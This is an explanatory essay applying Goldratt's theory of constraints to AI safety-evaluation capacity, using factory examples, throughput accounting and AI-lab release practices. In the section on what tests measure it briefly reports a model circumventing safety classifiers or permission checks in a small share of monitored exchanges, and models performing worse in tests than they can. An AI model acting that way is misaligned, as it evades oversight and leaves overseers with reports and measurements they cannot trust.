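# Is safety-evaluation throughput the binding constraint on AI deployment? Goldratt's bottleneck theory applied to evaluation capacity

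## Pre-release safety evaluation and the meaning of a binding constraint

Safety evaluation means testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities, unsafe behaviour or weak protection against misuse. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models before release, as do outside organisations, both private and governmental. The work takes skilled staff, computing power, access to the model and time.

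Eliyahu Goldratt, an Israeli physicist who turned to factory scheduling, built a management theory and a five-step routine on the idea that one station usually limits a whole production line. Safety evaluation looks like a good candidate for that station in AI deployment, because new models arrive quickly and careful testing is slow. But Goldratt wrote about factories, and applying his idea to AI testing is an inference that no published study supports. Whether it applies depends on what happens between training and release, and on what "limits" means.

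### From the end of training to release

In pre-training, the main training phase, a developer feeds a model huge amounts of text and other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In post-training, which comes next, the developer's researchers, with help from paid contractors, reward the answers they want and penalise the ones they don't. Developers typically alternate between rounds of this training and rounds of tests until the model meets their specification, so testing begins well before the model is finished.

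Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a well-documented case. According to its system card (the document a developer publishes to describe a model and its tests), Anthropic saved "snapshots" of the model during training and evaluated several of them, so part of the testing could run alongside training. It also kept a "helpful-only" version without safeguards to measure what the model could do. Early signs pointed to a large jump in ability. Before letting staff use an early version widely, Anthropic held its first 24-hour alignment review, a check for harmful behaviour by the model itself, because it feared damage to its own infrastructure. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February.

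That date marks internal deployment, when the company that built a model starts using it, which can be long before public release. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed harms that a test just before launch comes too late to prevent in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*: thieves can steal the model, employees can misuse it, and the model can pursue unintended goals while it works on the company's systems. METR asked for at least a test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. Counting only public launches would miss any delay or rushing before internal deployment.

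Anthropic also had external groups, including government organisations, test Mythos Preview for risks involving cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that third-party evaluators usually get access through one-off contracts, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A late external evaluation will therefore not necessarily delay a launch, because the developer can go ahead with whatever results have come in unless a law or a promise forbids it.

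Meanwhile, engineers build the safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and limits on who gets access. Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos Preview, passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). This engineering can run alongside tests of what the model can do. But testers can't attack a safeguard until it exists, and if engineers repair a filter late, testers have to attack it again.

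At Anthropic, subject experts then write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides what the results mean for the company's standing assessment of catastrophic risk. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, for defensive security work, and says its formal safety policy did not require this restriction. When it launched Fable 5 in June, the company recalled telling the public that it hoped to offer such capabilities to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably.

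### What the tests measure

The tests fall into three main kinds, all of which appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house.

Dangerous-capability tests measure what the model could help someone do. Anthropic judged that this one could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Behavioural tests measure what the model tends to do of its own accord, such as deceiving users or working around restrictions. Anthropic ran automated audits and monitored its own staff's use of the model. The monitoring caught the model circumventing safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored exchanges. Safeguard tests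 measure whether the protections hold when people attack them (red-teaming) and how many harmless requests the filters block by mistake. Anthropic chose filters that it knew would stop some legitimate work, as a margin of safety.

Safety testing has no natural end point. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a red team that finds nothing has not shown that there is nothing to find, and models sometimes perform worse in a test than they could. Late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. The model had also saturated many of the most objective tests, scoring too near the maximum for the results to be informative, so the company relied on noisy trends and its own staff's impressions. Developers therefore have to decide how much testing is enough, and they can settle for less when the schedule is tight.

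Testing is also only one of the jobs that can take time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows older risk-management standards in separating three jobs: gathering evidence, deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and reducing it. From outside, a delay in any of these looks like "safety" holding up a model, and public argument tends not to distinguish them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), asked that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that third-party evaluators have time to confirm the result. Evaluation capacity is the amount of safety evaluation, at a stated quality, that people can complete in a given period. Only the third-party confirmation and the developer's own tests draw on it, so hiring more testers does little for a company whose filters don't work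 yet.

### A bakery with one oven

The vocabulary for all this comes from production, and bread is easier than AI. Suppose that a bakery's mixer can make dough for 60 loaves an hour, its oven can bake 40 and its packer can wrap 80 (the numbers are invented). Each figure is a capacity, the most that a station can finish in a period at a stated quality. Throughput is the number of loaves that actually get through the whole process per hour. With plenty of customers, the smallest capacity fixes it:

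throughput = min(60, 40, 80) = 40 loaves an hour

Now the owner buys a second mixer. The bakery can make dough for 120 loaves an hour, but the oven still bakes only 40, so unbaked dough piles up. The oven is the bottleneck, the station with the least capacity relative to the work sent to it. It is also a binding constraint, a limit that would improve the result if it were relaxed with all else fixed.

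A constraint's shadow price is the amount output rises when that constraint is loosened by one unit. Room in the oven for one more loaf an hour yields one more loaf an hour, so the shadow price of oven capacity is 1. For mixing capacity it is 0. These prices hold only over a range, because once the oven can bake 80 loaves an hour, the packer becomes the limit and more oven space adds no output.

A bottleneck is not always a binding constraint. On a slow Monday, when only 30 customers an hour come in, the oven is still the bakery's most heavily loaded station, at three-quarters of its capacity. But the bakery would not sell any more bread with a bigger oven, because it has too few customers. Every process has a most heavily loaded station, so even proof that evaluators have the heaviest workload in an AI company would not show whether they delay anything.

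Lead time is how long one loaf takes to get from flour to shelf, and most of it may be rising time. If dough has to rise for two hours, the first loaf is late, but the bakery can still produce 40 loaves an hour if its racks hold enough rising dough for 80. A faster yeast that needs only one hour would deliver the first loaf an hour sooner without changing hourly output. Rising time is therefore a binding constraint on lead time but not on throughput. For AI models, the same distinction is between deploying them sooner and deploying more of them.

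Another way to get around the limit of a small oven is to take the bread out half-baked. The oven then nominally handles 80 loaves an hour, which is why the definition of capacity includes the words "at a stated quality".

### Too little testing, late releases, fewer releases

People who call testing a bottleneck may mean that there is too little of it, that it delays releases, or that it limits how many models developers deploy. Too little testing is a quality problem, because the developer doesn't know enough about the model at release. Delays affect lead time, and a limit on the number of models affects throughput. Testing can fall far short without delaying releases or reducing their number.

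For example, a hypothetical developer plans six releases in a 48-week working year, one every eight weeks. One team tests the models one at a time, and would need 24 weeks to test each thoroughly. Engineers need eight weeks to finish each model's misuse filters, and management has fixed the launch dates. The testers therefore get the same eight weeks, complete a third of a thorough evaluation, and all six models are released on schedule. If the developer doubles the team and it works twice as fast, each model gets two-thirds of a thorough evaluation, but the number of releases and their dates don't change. The shadow price of evaluation capacity, measured in models released or days saved, is therefore zero, although the developer learns more about each model, which may well be worth the money.

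Suppose the developer now requires the thorough job to be complete before any model launches. The original team can clear 48 ÷ 24 = 2 models a year. Doubling its speed raises this to four, and tripling it allows all six. Up to that point testing binds in the full sense, because faster testing means more releases. If the developer instead hires two more teams of the original speed and staggers their work, it can also release six models a year. But each model then spends 24 weeks in testing, when the filters alone would have taken eight, so testing delays every release by 16 weeks without reducing the number of releases.

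The arithmetic shows only that these combinations are possible. Some of the record resembles the company with fixed launch dates. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out in testing that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The developers released the models with extra safeguards instead of waiting for more tests. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 although a test of automated influence campaigns had come back "inconclusive". This example is weaker evidence because the test was saturated and used simulated people as its targets, so more hours on it would not have settled the question.

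Developers can also reduce the amount of evaluation a model needs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published about six weeks after Fable 5 launched, starts from the judgement that the new model is no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose risks the company had already assessed. Such a comparison is sensible and presumably lets the same staff evaluate more models.

Would more evaluation capacity, at unchanged quality, let developers release more models or release them sooner? It would if testing sets the pace, in which case some models should have safeguards ready and be waiting for testers. Something else may set the pace instead, such as unfinished safeguards, weak security, a shortage of chips or the need for government permission. Anthropic's announcements of 30 November 2026 point to this second possibility. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models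 to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment. A third possibility is that developers cut testing short to meet a fixed launch date, because waiting for more tests risks losing market share to a less cautious rival. The answer may differ between companies, or from month to month at one company. A rule against launching before tests are complete could make testing the constraint at a company that would otherwise cut it short.

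## Goldratt's rules for a system with one bottleneck

Goldratt began working on factory scheduling in the late 1970s, when a neighbour who ran a chicken coop plant wanted to increase its output (Watson, Blackstone and Gardiner, *The evolution of a management philosophy*, 2007). Goldratt wrote a scheduling program that soon tripled production, and within a few years large manufacturers were buying the software. Its schedules kept some machines busy and left others idle for part of the day, but most American plants judged workers by how busy they were. Some workers therefore ignored the schedule and made parts that nobody needed yet, which disrupted the flow of materials.

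Goldratt and Jeff Cox published *The Goal* in 1984, largely to persuade such workers to follow the schedule. It is a bestselling novel about a plant manager, Alex Rogo, who saves his factory with help from a mentor called Jonah. Goldratt then explained the method in two nonfiction books published in 1990, *Theory of Constraints* and *The Haystack Syndrome*.

### The five focusing steps

Before taking any of the steps, managers have to define the system's goal and choose how to measure progress towards it, as Mabin explains in *Goldratt's "Theory of Constraints" Thinking Processes*. Goldratt took a business's goal to be making money, which he measured with throughput money, or sales revenue minus the costs that vary directly with each unit sold. The steps are listed below, with examples from the novel taken from *The Goal*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides.

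1. Identify the constraint. Managers look for whatever limits the output of the whole system, and put a number on its capacity if they can. In the novel it is a machine called the NCX-10 and a heat-treatment oven. The step forbids improving whatever happens to be easiest to improve.
2. Exploit the constraint. They get as much as possible out of the capacity they already have. Rogo stops letting the NCX-10 stand idle over lunch. The step forbids spending money on more capacity at this stage.
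3. Subordinate everything else. The other stations supply what the constraint can use and then stop. Rogo's staff put red and green tags on parts to show which ones workers should take first. The step forbids running the other stations flat out so that they look efficient.
4. Elevate the constraint. If output is still too low, managers add capacity. Rogo brings an old machine back into use and sends some heat treatment to an outside firm. The step forbids adding capacity anywhere else.
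5. If the constraint has moved, start again. The step forbids inertia, the habit of keeping rules that suited the old constraint. The coloured tags eventually cause problems of their own.

Goldratt puts exploiting a constraint, or getting the most out of it, before adding capacity. In *Introducing in-between decision points to TOC's five focusing steps*, Pretorius explains that exploiting uses what is already there, while new capacity normally takes investment and time. Managers usually want to spend money on a constraint as soon as they find it. Pretorius also finds a gap in the steps, because a constraint can be a shortage of customers or a bad company rule as well as a slow machine. Since a bad rule isn't worth exploiting, he skips exploiting and subordinating in that case and goes straight to replacing the rule.

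"Bottleneck" is the narrower term. LitCharts' study guide to *The Goal* quotes a passage from the novel in which Jonah defines a bottleneck as a resource whose capacity is no greater than the demand on it. By that definition, the bakery's oven stops being a bottleneck on a slow Monday, when orders fall below its capacity.

### What an hour is worth

Goldratt's best-known rule is that an hour lost at a bottleneck is an hour lost for the entire system, while an hour saved anywhere else gains the system nothing. The MIT slides illustrate it with a line of three departments. Department A can make 100 units a week, B can make 75 and C can make 110, and each finished unit earns $100 in profit. For $100,000, the company could raise B's capacity by 25 units a week and also save $20,000 a year in labour. The whole line would then produce 100 units a week instead of 75, which is worth 25 × $100 × 52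 = $130,000 a year, so the investment would pay for itself in less than ten months. B's manager, who sees only the labour saving, calculates that it would take five years. Spending the same sum on C would not increase the line's output.

In a 40-hour week, A needs only 30 hours to make the 75 units that B can handle. If A breaks down for an hour, its staff can catch up during their ten idle hours, as long as B has stock to work on meanwhile. If they save an hour, they have 11 idle hours instead of ten. B has no idle hours, so when it stops for an hour the company loses almost two units, and neither A nor C can make up for them.

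The rule applies only to throughput. An hour saved at another station can still get a particular item finished sooner, as the faster yeast did in the bakery. The rule also assumes that every unit has to pass through the bottleneck. A factory can't sell a part that still needs heat treatment, but an AI developer with a fixed launch date can release a half-tested model, so an hour lost in testing need not delay the release. Finally, the rule requires the bottleneck to stay in one place. Trietsch (2004), in *From the Flawed "Theory of Constraints" to Hierarchically Balancing Criticalities (HBC)*, says this never happens in a real plant because the capacity of every station varies.

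### Dice and matches

*The Goal* demonstrates varying capacity with a game. At lunch on a hike with a troop of scouts, Rogo sets out a row of bowls as work stations, with matches as the product. Martin gives the rules in *Goldratt's Dice Game or Match-Bowl Experiment*. Each boy in turn rolls a die and moves that many matches from the previous bowl into his own, or all of them if there are fewer. Every station therefore has the same capacity, which varies from one to six matches a round and averages 3.5. It seems that the line should also deliver an average of 3.5 matches a round.

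In the first round Andy rolls a two. Ben rolls a four and Chuck a five, but each can pass on only the two matches that reached him, as LitCharts summarises the scene. A low roll holds back everyone further down the line, while a high roll is wasted if the bowl before it is nearly empty. With two stations that start empty, the number of matches that get through in the first round is the lower of two dice. The chance that both dice show at least *k* is ((7 − *k*)/6)², and adding this up for *k* from 1 to 6 gives the mean:

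(36 + 25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1) / 36 = 91/36 ≈ 2.53

With five stations the same calculation gives about 1.57, less than half of what each station can do on average.

After the first round, though, later players can draw on matches left in their bowls when the boy before them rolls badly. The blogger davidedc, in *Let's talk about Lean*, simulated a line of five and found that the average rose towards 3.5 matches a round as the game went on, from 2.97 after 100 rounds to 3.40 after 4,600. According to Washington State University's teaching notes for the game, a line with leftover stock will still fall below average every time. That is probably true over another ten rounds, but in the long run the lost output comes from limits on stock.

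Large stocks are expensive, and an item that joins a long queue waits a long time. The other protection is spare capacity. An evaluation team with exactly enough staff for the year's planned models has neither protection if the models arrive one at a time and some arrive late. It can't save the weeks it spent waiting and use them when two models arrive together.

### Drum, buffer and rope

Goldratt recommends organizing the line around one slow station instead of trying to give every station the same capacity. This idea also comes from the hike, where the slowest boy, Herbie, is in the middle of the line and the faster boys ahead of him keep pulling away. One scout suggests roping the boys together, and another suggests a drummer to keep everyone in step. The drummer should be Herbie, so that the line moves at his pace.

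In *Theory of constraints*, Blackstone (2001) describes a factory with six stations in a row that can handle 15, 12, 18, 10, 14 and 15 widgets an hour. Customers would buy 12 an hour. The fourth station is the slowest, at 10 an hour, and is called the drum. A pile of unfinished widgets in front of it, called the buffer, keeps it working when an earlier station breaks down. The rope is a signal that lets new material into the factory only as fast as the fourth station uses it up.

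The first station therefore has to stand idle for a third of the time. If a manager insists on using it fully, 15 widgets an hour will enter a line that can finish only ten. Spare capacity also lets a station refill the buffer after a stoppage. If the second station stops for an hour, the drum takes ten widgets from the buffer. Once repaired, the second station can send 12 an hour, two more than the drum needs, so it refills the buffer in five hours. Blackstone calls this margin protective capacity. If management speeds up the fourth station to 12 an hour, the margin at the second station disappears, so that station needs more capacity as well.

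Trietsch thinks universities should stop teaching the scheme. The rope limits only the work ahead of the bottleneck, so if a later station becomes the slowest, unfinished goods pile up in front of it without limit. He would run the rope from the last station and cap the total amount of work in the factory. He also objects to keeping the bottleneck busy regardless of the consequences. In a simple queueing model where work arrives at random, on average exactly as fast as the bottleneck can do it, keeping the bottleneck busy 95% of the time requires room for 19 items, 99% requires room for 99, and 99.9% requires room for 999.

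Trietsch also finds a contradiction in the five steps. Goldratt forbids a balanced plant, yet every time managers elevate the weakest station, they make the plant more balanced. Trietsch's own rule of thumb is that the share of time a resource spends as the bottleneck should roughly match its share of the system's economic value, so expensive resources should be the bottleneck more often than cheap ones. If evaluation accounted for 5% of the value of a developer's whole operation (an invented figure), it should be the bottleneck about 5% of the time. A company whose expensive chips regularly stood idle because it lacked testers would have hired too few of them. The rule assumes that managers can buy capacity in small amounts at a steady price, which is doubtful for rare experts.

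### Where inspection belongs

The MIT slides list ten ways to manage a bottleneck, including putting quality control in front of it. Suppose one in ten of the widgets reaching Blackstone's fourth station is defective. If inspectors check only finished widgets, the fourth station spends six minutes of every hour on scrap and the line delivers nine good widgets. If they check before the fourth station, the earlier stations have to send about 11 an hour to supply ten good ones, which they can do because the slowest of them handles 12. The line then delivers ten good widgets an hour without a new machine.

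Safety evaluation is itself a form of inspection, so the rule can't apply in the same way if evaluation is the bottleneck. The reasoning still applies within the evaluation, where quick checks should come first and scarce experts last. For example, a group of human red-teamers might have 120 hours a month and need 40 to attack one version of a misuse filter, so it can examine three versions a month. If one version in three has a hole that an automated attack would find in minutes, the group spends a third of its time on filters that engineers will have to repair and send back. Running the automated attack first frees that time for filters that need an expert.

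Quick screening is safe in that example because the screen only rejects. A flawed version that the screen misses still goes to the experts, and a false alarm only wastes some of the engineers' time. It's riskier to let a screen clear a model so that experts spend less time on it or never see it, because then nobody may catch the screen's mistakes. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 5 with Fable 5 was partly a screen of this second kind, and it depends on the company having measured the new model's abilities correctly.

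### The steps at an evaluation team

The following example extrapolates from factories and uses invented numbers. The hypothetical developer from earlier wants six releases in a 48-week working year but won't launch a model until its tests are complete. Its one testing team needs 24 weeks per model, so it can release only two.

Managers first have to decide what they are trying to increase. If they count only releases, the rule requiring complete tests is a policy constraint, and under Pretorius's version of the method they should replace it. If they want releases whose risks they understand, the rule is part of the specification. Goldratt's method works with either goal but gives opposite advice for each, so it can't be used to decide how much testing a model should get.

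To identify the constraint, the managers would compare the dates when each model and its safeguards were ready with the dates when testers started and finished. If finished models sat for weeks before testers could start, that would suggest that evaluation is the constraint. A heavy workload alone would not. The managers would also look inside the evaluation team, because the constraint may be two biologists whose work is needed for every model. If so, the managers would not hire testers across the board.

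Exploiting the constraint means reserving the scarce evaluators' hours for evaluation. Perhaps the team spends six of its 24 weeks waiting for access to the model, fixing test software and formatting reports. If other staff handle access, repairs and formatting, a thorough evaluation takes 18 weeks and the team can evaluate 48 ÷ 18 ≈ 2.7 models a year. Managers are not allowed to save the time by dropping tests.

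Under subordination, engineers would deliver filters in the order in which testers can take them, and researchers would start new models only as fast as the testers finish old ones. This pacing is the rope, and it prevents a queue of candidate models that would go out of date while they waited. Anthropic's training delay of November 2026 was mainly for security and alignment reasons, though from outside it may look like a rope. A rope would also be costly, since it leaves chips and researchers idle to suit a small group of testers, whereas idle stations in Goldratt's factory cost little. Here Trietsch's rule favours adding testers early instead of waiting until everything else has been tried.

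Elevating the bottleneck means adding testers, computing power for tests, or outside evaluators. At 18 weeks per model, two teams could clear 5.3 models a year. Three could clear eight, which is enough for the planned six with a margin for late arrivals. Hiring more filter engineers at this stage would not increase the number of releases.

With three teams, the constraint has probably moved, perhaps to the filters or to computer security. The managers then have to look for rules left over from the shortage. For instance, skipping low-priority tests might have been defensible when testers were scarce, but staff could easily keep doing it out of habit.

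### Results in industry

Many companies have reported large gains from Goldratt's method. Watson and colleagues pass on these averages from a review of published cases by Mabin and Balderstone:

| Measure | Average change | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Time from order to delivery | 70% shorter | 32 |
| Manufacturing cycle time | 65% shorter | 14 |
| Inventory | 49% lower | 32 |
| Throughput or revenue | 63% higher | 22 |
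| Due-date performance | 44% better | 13 |

The revenue figure excludes Lucent Technologies, which reported a 600% rise. A later article, *The performance of the theory of constraints methodology* (Mabin and Balderstone, 2003), analysed more than 80 applications, mostly in manufacturing, and stated that extensive searches had found no reports of failure.

Companies publicise their successes, and a collection of successful cases can't show how often Goldratt's method works. Some attempts to use his original software did fail. Watson and colleagues mention several plants that had trouble implementing it, and a lawsuit by M&M Mars after an unsuccessful attempt. The success stories also tend to lack a comparison. Blackstone reports that Kent Moore Cabinets, a Texas firm, went from $6 million to $10 million in sales within a year of adopting drum-buffer-rope, with the same 120 employees. The figures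 don't show how much the firm would have grown anyway.

Studies comparing Goldratt's method with just-in-time production, which keeps stocks low by making parts only when the next station needs them, have had conflicting results. Watson and colleagues cite studies in which Goldratt's method gave more output with less inventory, one in which it gave less output with more inventory, and one in which the better method depended on how much stock the line held. They attribute the conflict to loose definitions of the method, which let researchers test different things under one name. In 2003, fewer than 5% of American manufacturing plants were using Goldratt's method to drive their improvement work. The published cases make it plausible that a plant can gain a lot by attending to its slowest station, but we can't use them to predict how much an evaluation team would gain.

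Trietsch's other complaint is that Goldratt gets credit for ideas that other people had first. *Why a Critical Path By Any Other Name Would Smell Less Sweet*, also by Trietsch, gives earlier sources for the most important ones. Its main example is critical-path planning, where a project manager finds the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date and concentrates on it. Trietsch (2005) says Goldratt's steps are "not really a theory", but calls them a useful focusing heuristic with an impressive track record. The earlier paper also admits that Goldratt explained these insights better than most teachers, including Trietsch himself.

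Pretorius replies that such criticism doesn't invalidate any of the five steps, even where it is right about who came first. He accepts that their scientific foundation, at least for physical constraints, is linear programming, a mathematical technique for finding the best plan within fixed limits. But he cites Mabin and Gibson's argument that the steps give better results than linear programming alone, because they prompt managers to change the limits as well as plan within them.

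## Throughput accounting and the ranking of work at the bottleneck

A bottleneck can run all day and still be used for the wrong work. In his focusing steps, Goldratt tells managers to get as much as possible out of the bottleneck, but when several jobs need it at once, they also have to decide which go first. An evaluation team with more models waiting than it can test has the same problem. Goldratt's solution is part of throughput accounting, a system he explained in *The Haystack Syndrome*.

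### Accounts without product costs

The system has three basic measures. The first is throughput money (T): if a $100 sale uses $30 of materials, T is $70, in an example from Murphy (2003), who summarises the book. Many articles subtract only materials, but Watson and colleagues point out that Goldratt also subtracts subcontracting, sales commissions, customs duties and transport. Inventory, or investment (I), is the money tied up in goods the company intends to sell and in its machines. Operating expense (OE) is what the company spends on turning I into T, including wages, interest and electricity. Two familiar figures follow from these:

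net profit = T − OE

return on investment = (T − OE) / I

Cost accountants also divide OE among the products, so that each product has its own cost and profit. Goldratt refuses to do this. A company pays wages to people, not to products, so in his view only the company as a whole has a net profit. He also values unfinished goods at the cost of their materials, which stops a manager from showing a profit by building up stock. He puts raising T ahead of cutting expenses, because expenses can't fall below zero while T has no upper limit.

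Wages don't affect the choice between products in this system. The reason given in ACCA's *Throughput accounting and the theory of constraints, part 2* is that a company has to pay its workers even when their machine is idle. That is reasonable over a few weeks, but over a longer period managers can hire or dismiss people. Kee and Schmidt found that managers' control over labour and overhead determines when Goldratt's method gives the best choice of products.

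At an AI developer, throughput (T) would be what customers pay minus the cost of the computing that serves them. Evaluators' salaries would be operating expense (OE), and trained models waiting for testers would be part of inventory (I). The developer has already paid to train every waiting model, so training costs shouldn't affect the order in which they are tested.

### P and Q

Goldratt demonstrates his ranking rule with an imaginary factory that makes two products, P and Q. It has four machines, A to D, each available for 2,400 minutes a week, and its operating expense is $6,000 a week.

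| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $90 | $100 |
| Materials | $45 | $40 |
| T per unit | $45 | $60 |
| Weekly demand | 100 | 50 |
| Minutes on machine B | 15 | 30 |
| Minutes on all four machines | 60 | 50 |

The factory cannot make everything it can sell, because machine B would have to run for 100 × 15 + 50 × 30 = 3,000 minutes, 600 more than are available. The other three machines have time to spare. Meeting all the demand would bring in 100 × $45 + 50 × $60 = $7,500 of T and leave a profit of $1,500.

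Q looks better than P on every figure managers would normally check. It sells for more, its materials are cheaper and it takes less work in total. If the factory makes all 50 Qs first, they use 1,500 minutes on machine B, which leaves 900 minutes for 60 Ps. T is then $3,000 + $2,700 = $5,700, and the factory loses $300 a week.

Goldratt instead divides each product's T by the time it needs at the bottleneck. P earns $45 in 15 minutes, or $3 a minute, while Q earns $60 in 30 minutes, or $2 a minute. The factory should therefore make all 100 Ps and use the last 900 minutes for 30 Qs. *P&Q Answer*, from A Guide to Implementing the Theory of Constraints, shows that this raises T to $4,500 + $1,800 = $6,300 and turns a $300 loss into a $300 profit, with the same machines and customers. Murphy notes that the sales staff earn less commission on P, so they may not like the new plan.

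Jensen (2004), in *Product Mix Problem*, asks students what one more minute on each machine in the same factory would be worth. An extra minute on machine B is worth $2, its shadow price, because the time goes to Q, the less valuable product. That price holds for the next 600 minutes, until the factory has met all the demand for Q. An extra minute on any other machine is worth nothing. The average minute on B earns $6,300 ÷ 2,400, or about $2.63, so managers who used the average to decide whether to buy more capacity would pay too much. Evaluators would make the same mistake if they divided their company's revenue by their working hours to estimate what another tester would bring in.

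A product's rank also depends on which machine is the bottleneck. Goldratt continues the example by adding a second market in Japan. The factory buys another machine, and the bottleneck moves from B to A, where P needs 15 minutes and Q needs ten. According to A Guide to Implementing the Theory of Constraints, P still earns $3 per minute at the bottleneck but Q now earns $6, so the factory should no longer put P first.

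### Choosing which releases to test

The next example uses invented numbers to extend the rule from factories to AI testing. A developer has 1,000 hours of specialist testing time this quarter and won't launch a model until its tests are complete. Three releases are ready for testing.

| Release | T | Hours needed | T per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100m | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| B | $60m | 400 | $150,000 |
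| C | $55m | 500 | $110,000 |

If managers rank the releases by total value, they test A first, which uses all the available hours and brings in $100m. If they rank by value per hour, they test B and then C, which together take 900 hours and bring in $115m. A, the most valuable release, ranks last by this measure because it takes so many hours to test.

The ranking depends on accurate dollar figures. Each should be the amount the release adds to the company's T, which may be much less than its sales. If $40m of B's $60m came from customers who switched from one of the company's older models, B would add only $20m, or $50,000 an hour, and would drop to last place. If a release that misses this quarter can launch in the next one, the company loses only the sales it would have made in the meantime, and managers should rank releases by the cost of waiting.

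### Releases that can't be split

If the developer also has a small fourth release, D, worth $20m and needing 120 hours, D ranks first at about $167,000 an hour. The managers test D and then B, which takes 520 hours. That leaves 480 hours, but C needs 500. The developer ends the quarter with $80m instead of the $115m it could have had by skipping D.

This problem did not arise with P and Q because each unit took at most 30 of machine B's 2,400 minutes, so the factory could fill its spare time almost exactly. A whole model is more like a single large order. *Theory of constraints and the combinatorial complexity of the product-mix decision* (Linhares, 2009) proves that when a factory can only make whole units, Goldratt's rule can fail even with a single bottleneck. The best plan can include the product with both the lowest margin and the lowest T per bottleneck hour. The paper also shows that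 the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

This problem is manageable for an AI developer. Four releases allow only 16 combinations, which a manager can check on paper, and twenty allow about a million, which a computer can check in moments.

The developer may not have to choose. *The TOC-based algorithm for solving product mix problems* (Hsu and Chung, 1998) defends fractional answers for factories because workers can finish one period's leftover work in the next. The testers could likewise spend their last 480 hours on C and finish it at the start of the next quarter. C would launch slightly late, but the company would still get most of the $135m that B, C and D are worth together. The delay would do serious damage only if the deadline is hard, for instance because the specialists' contracts run out.

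Another solution is to find 20 more hours. *The Haystack Syndrome* describes a manager who proposes a change that costs $3,000 and makes his own machine a minute slower on every part. A cost accountant would reject it, but it pays off if it frees enough time at the bottleneck. Likewise, engineers might spend 60 extra hours preparing test software to save specialists 20. Those 20 hours would let the developer test B, C and D, which adds $20m, or $1m for each hour saved. Saving 19 hours would add nothing within the quarter. When releases are few and large, the shadow price of testing time can therefore stay at zero as hours are added, then jump when there are enough for another release.

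### Two scarce resources

Goldratt's rule also requires choosing one constrained resource to divide by, and there may be two. Plenert (1993), in *Optimizing theory of constraints when multiple constrained resources exist*, found the procedure inefficient in that case and recommended integer linear programming instead.

Warren's *Production Mix Problems* gives a case with two products and two workstations, small enough to check by hand. The table shows how many hours each product needs at each station.

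| | Earns | Hours at station 1 | Hours at station 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Product 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hours available | | 75 | 100 |

If managers treat station 1 as the bottleneck, product 2 earns more per hour there (1 against 2/3). They make 50 of it, which uses up station 2's time and earns 50. If they treat station 2 as the bottleneck, product 1 earns more per hour (2 against 1/2). They make 25 of it, which uses up station 1's time and again earns 50. But making ten of product 1 and 45 of product 2 would earn 65. Managers can't find this plan by ranking, because they make as much as possible of one product before considering the other. Warren constructs cases with more products and stations in which the shortfall grows without limit. With ten products and ten stations, the ranked plan earns 100 when the factory could earn at least 500.

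Testing an AI model could easily involve two such limits, for example biologists and computing power, or biologists and security experts. Asking which one is *the* bottleneck then makes little sense. In Warren's example, an extra hour is worth 0.6 at station 1 and 0.2 at station 2, so both constraints bind, but time at station 1 is worth three times as much.

In 1992, Luebbe and Finch concluded that linear programming did no better than ranking by return per unit of the constraint. Warren objects that they relied on a single example. Balakrishnan and Cheng (2000), in *Theory of constraints and linear programming*, modified that example and showed that some of the conclusions don't hold in general. They preferred linear programming, and the same journal printed a response from Luebbe and Finch.

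Goldratt's defenders have tried to repair the rule. In Hsu and Chung's example, a factory makes four products on seven machines. Ranking the products by their return on the most overloaded machine produces a plan that needs 2,900 minutes on a second machine and 2,950 on a third, although each has only 2,400. Hsu and Chung's version then recalculates the returns for the machine with the largest remaining overload, cuts production, and repeats until the plan fits. Each step gives the same result as a standard method of linear programming, which is reassuring but also means that the repaired rule is effectively linear programming.

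Watson and colleagues report a broader defence, that mathematically optimal schedules fail in real factories because conditions vary. Warren's best plan uses every hour at both stations, so one absence would disrupt it. But managers who want some slack can plan as if each station had 10% less time than it really does. The best plan then still earns about 58, compared with 50 from ranking. A stronger defence is that the focusing steps prompt managers to change the limits, but managers can do that and still use a computer to plan within the limits they have. Warren advises dropping the ranking rule altogether, since ordinary office software solves linear programs. The rule is still useful for a quick first guess, provided that somebody checks the alternatives.

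### What a test is worth

A more basic problem is that T counts sales, whereas people run safety tests to avoid harm. Testing appears in Goldratt's accounts only as an expense and a delay, so unless somebody amends the accounts, less testing always looks better in them. If the developer in the example did only half the tests, A, B and C would need 950 hours in total, and T would rise from $115m to $215m. With no tests, the developer could launch all four releases, and T would be $235m.

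Factories have a milder version of this problem because customers return faulty parts, so a missed fault eventually reduces T. AI developers also lose customers if a model works badly. But a model that is good at helping criminals may still satisfy everyone who pays for it, so failing to catch that fault may not reduce T.

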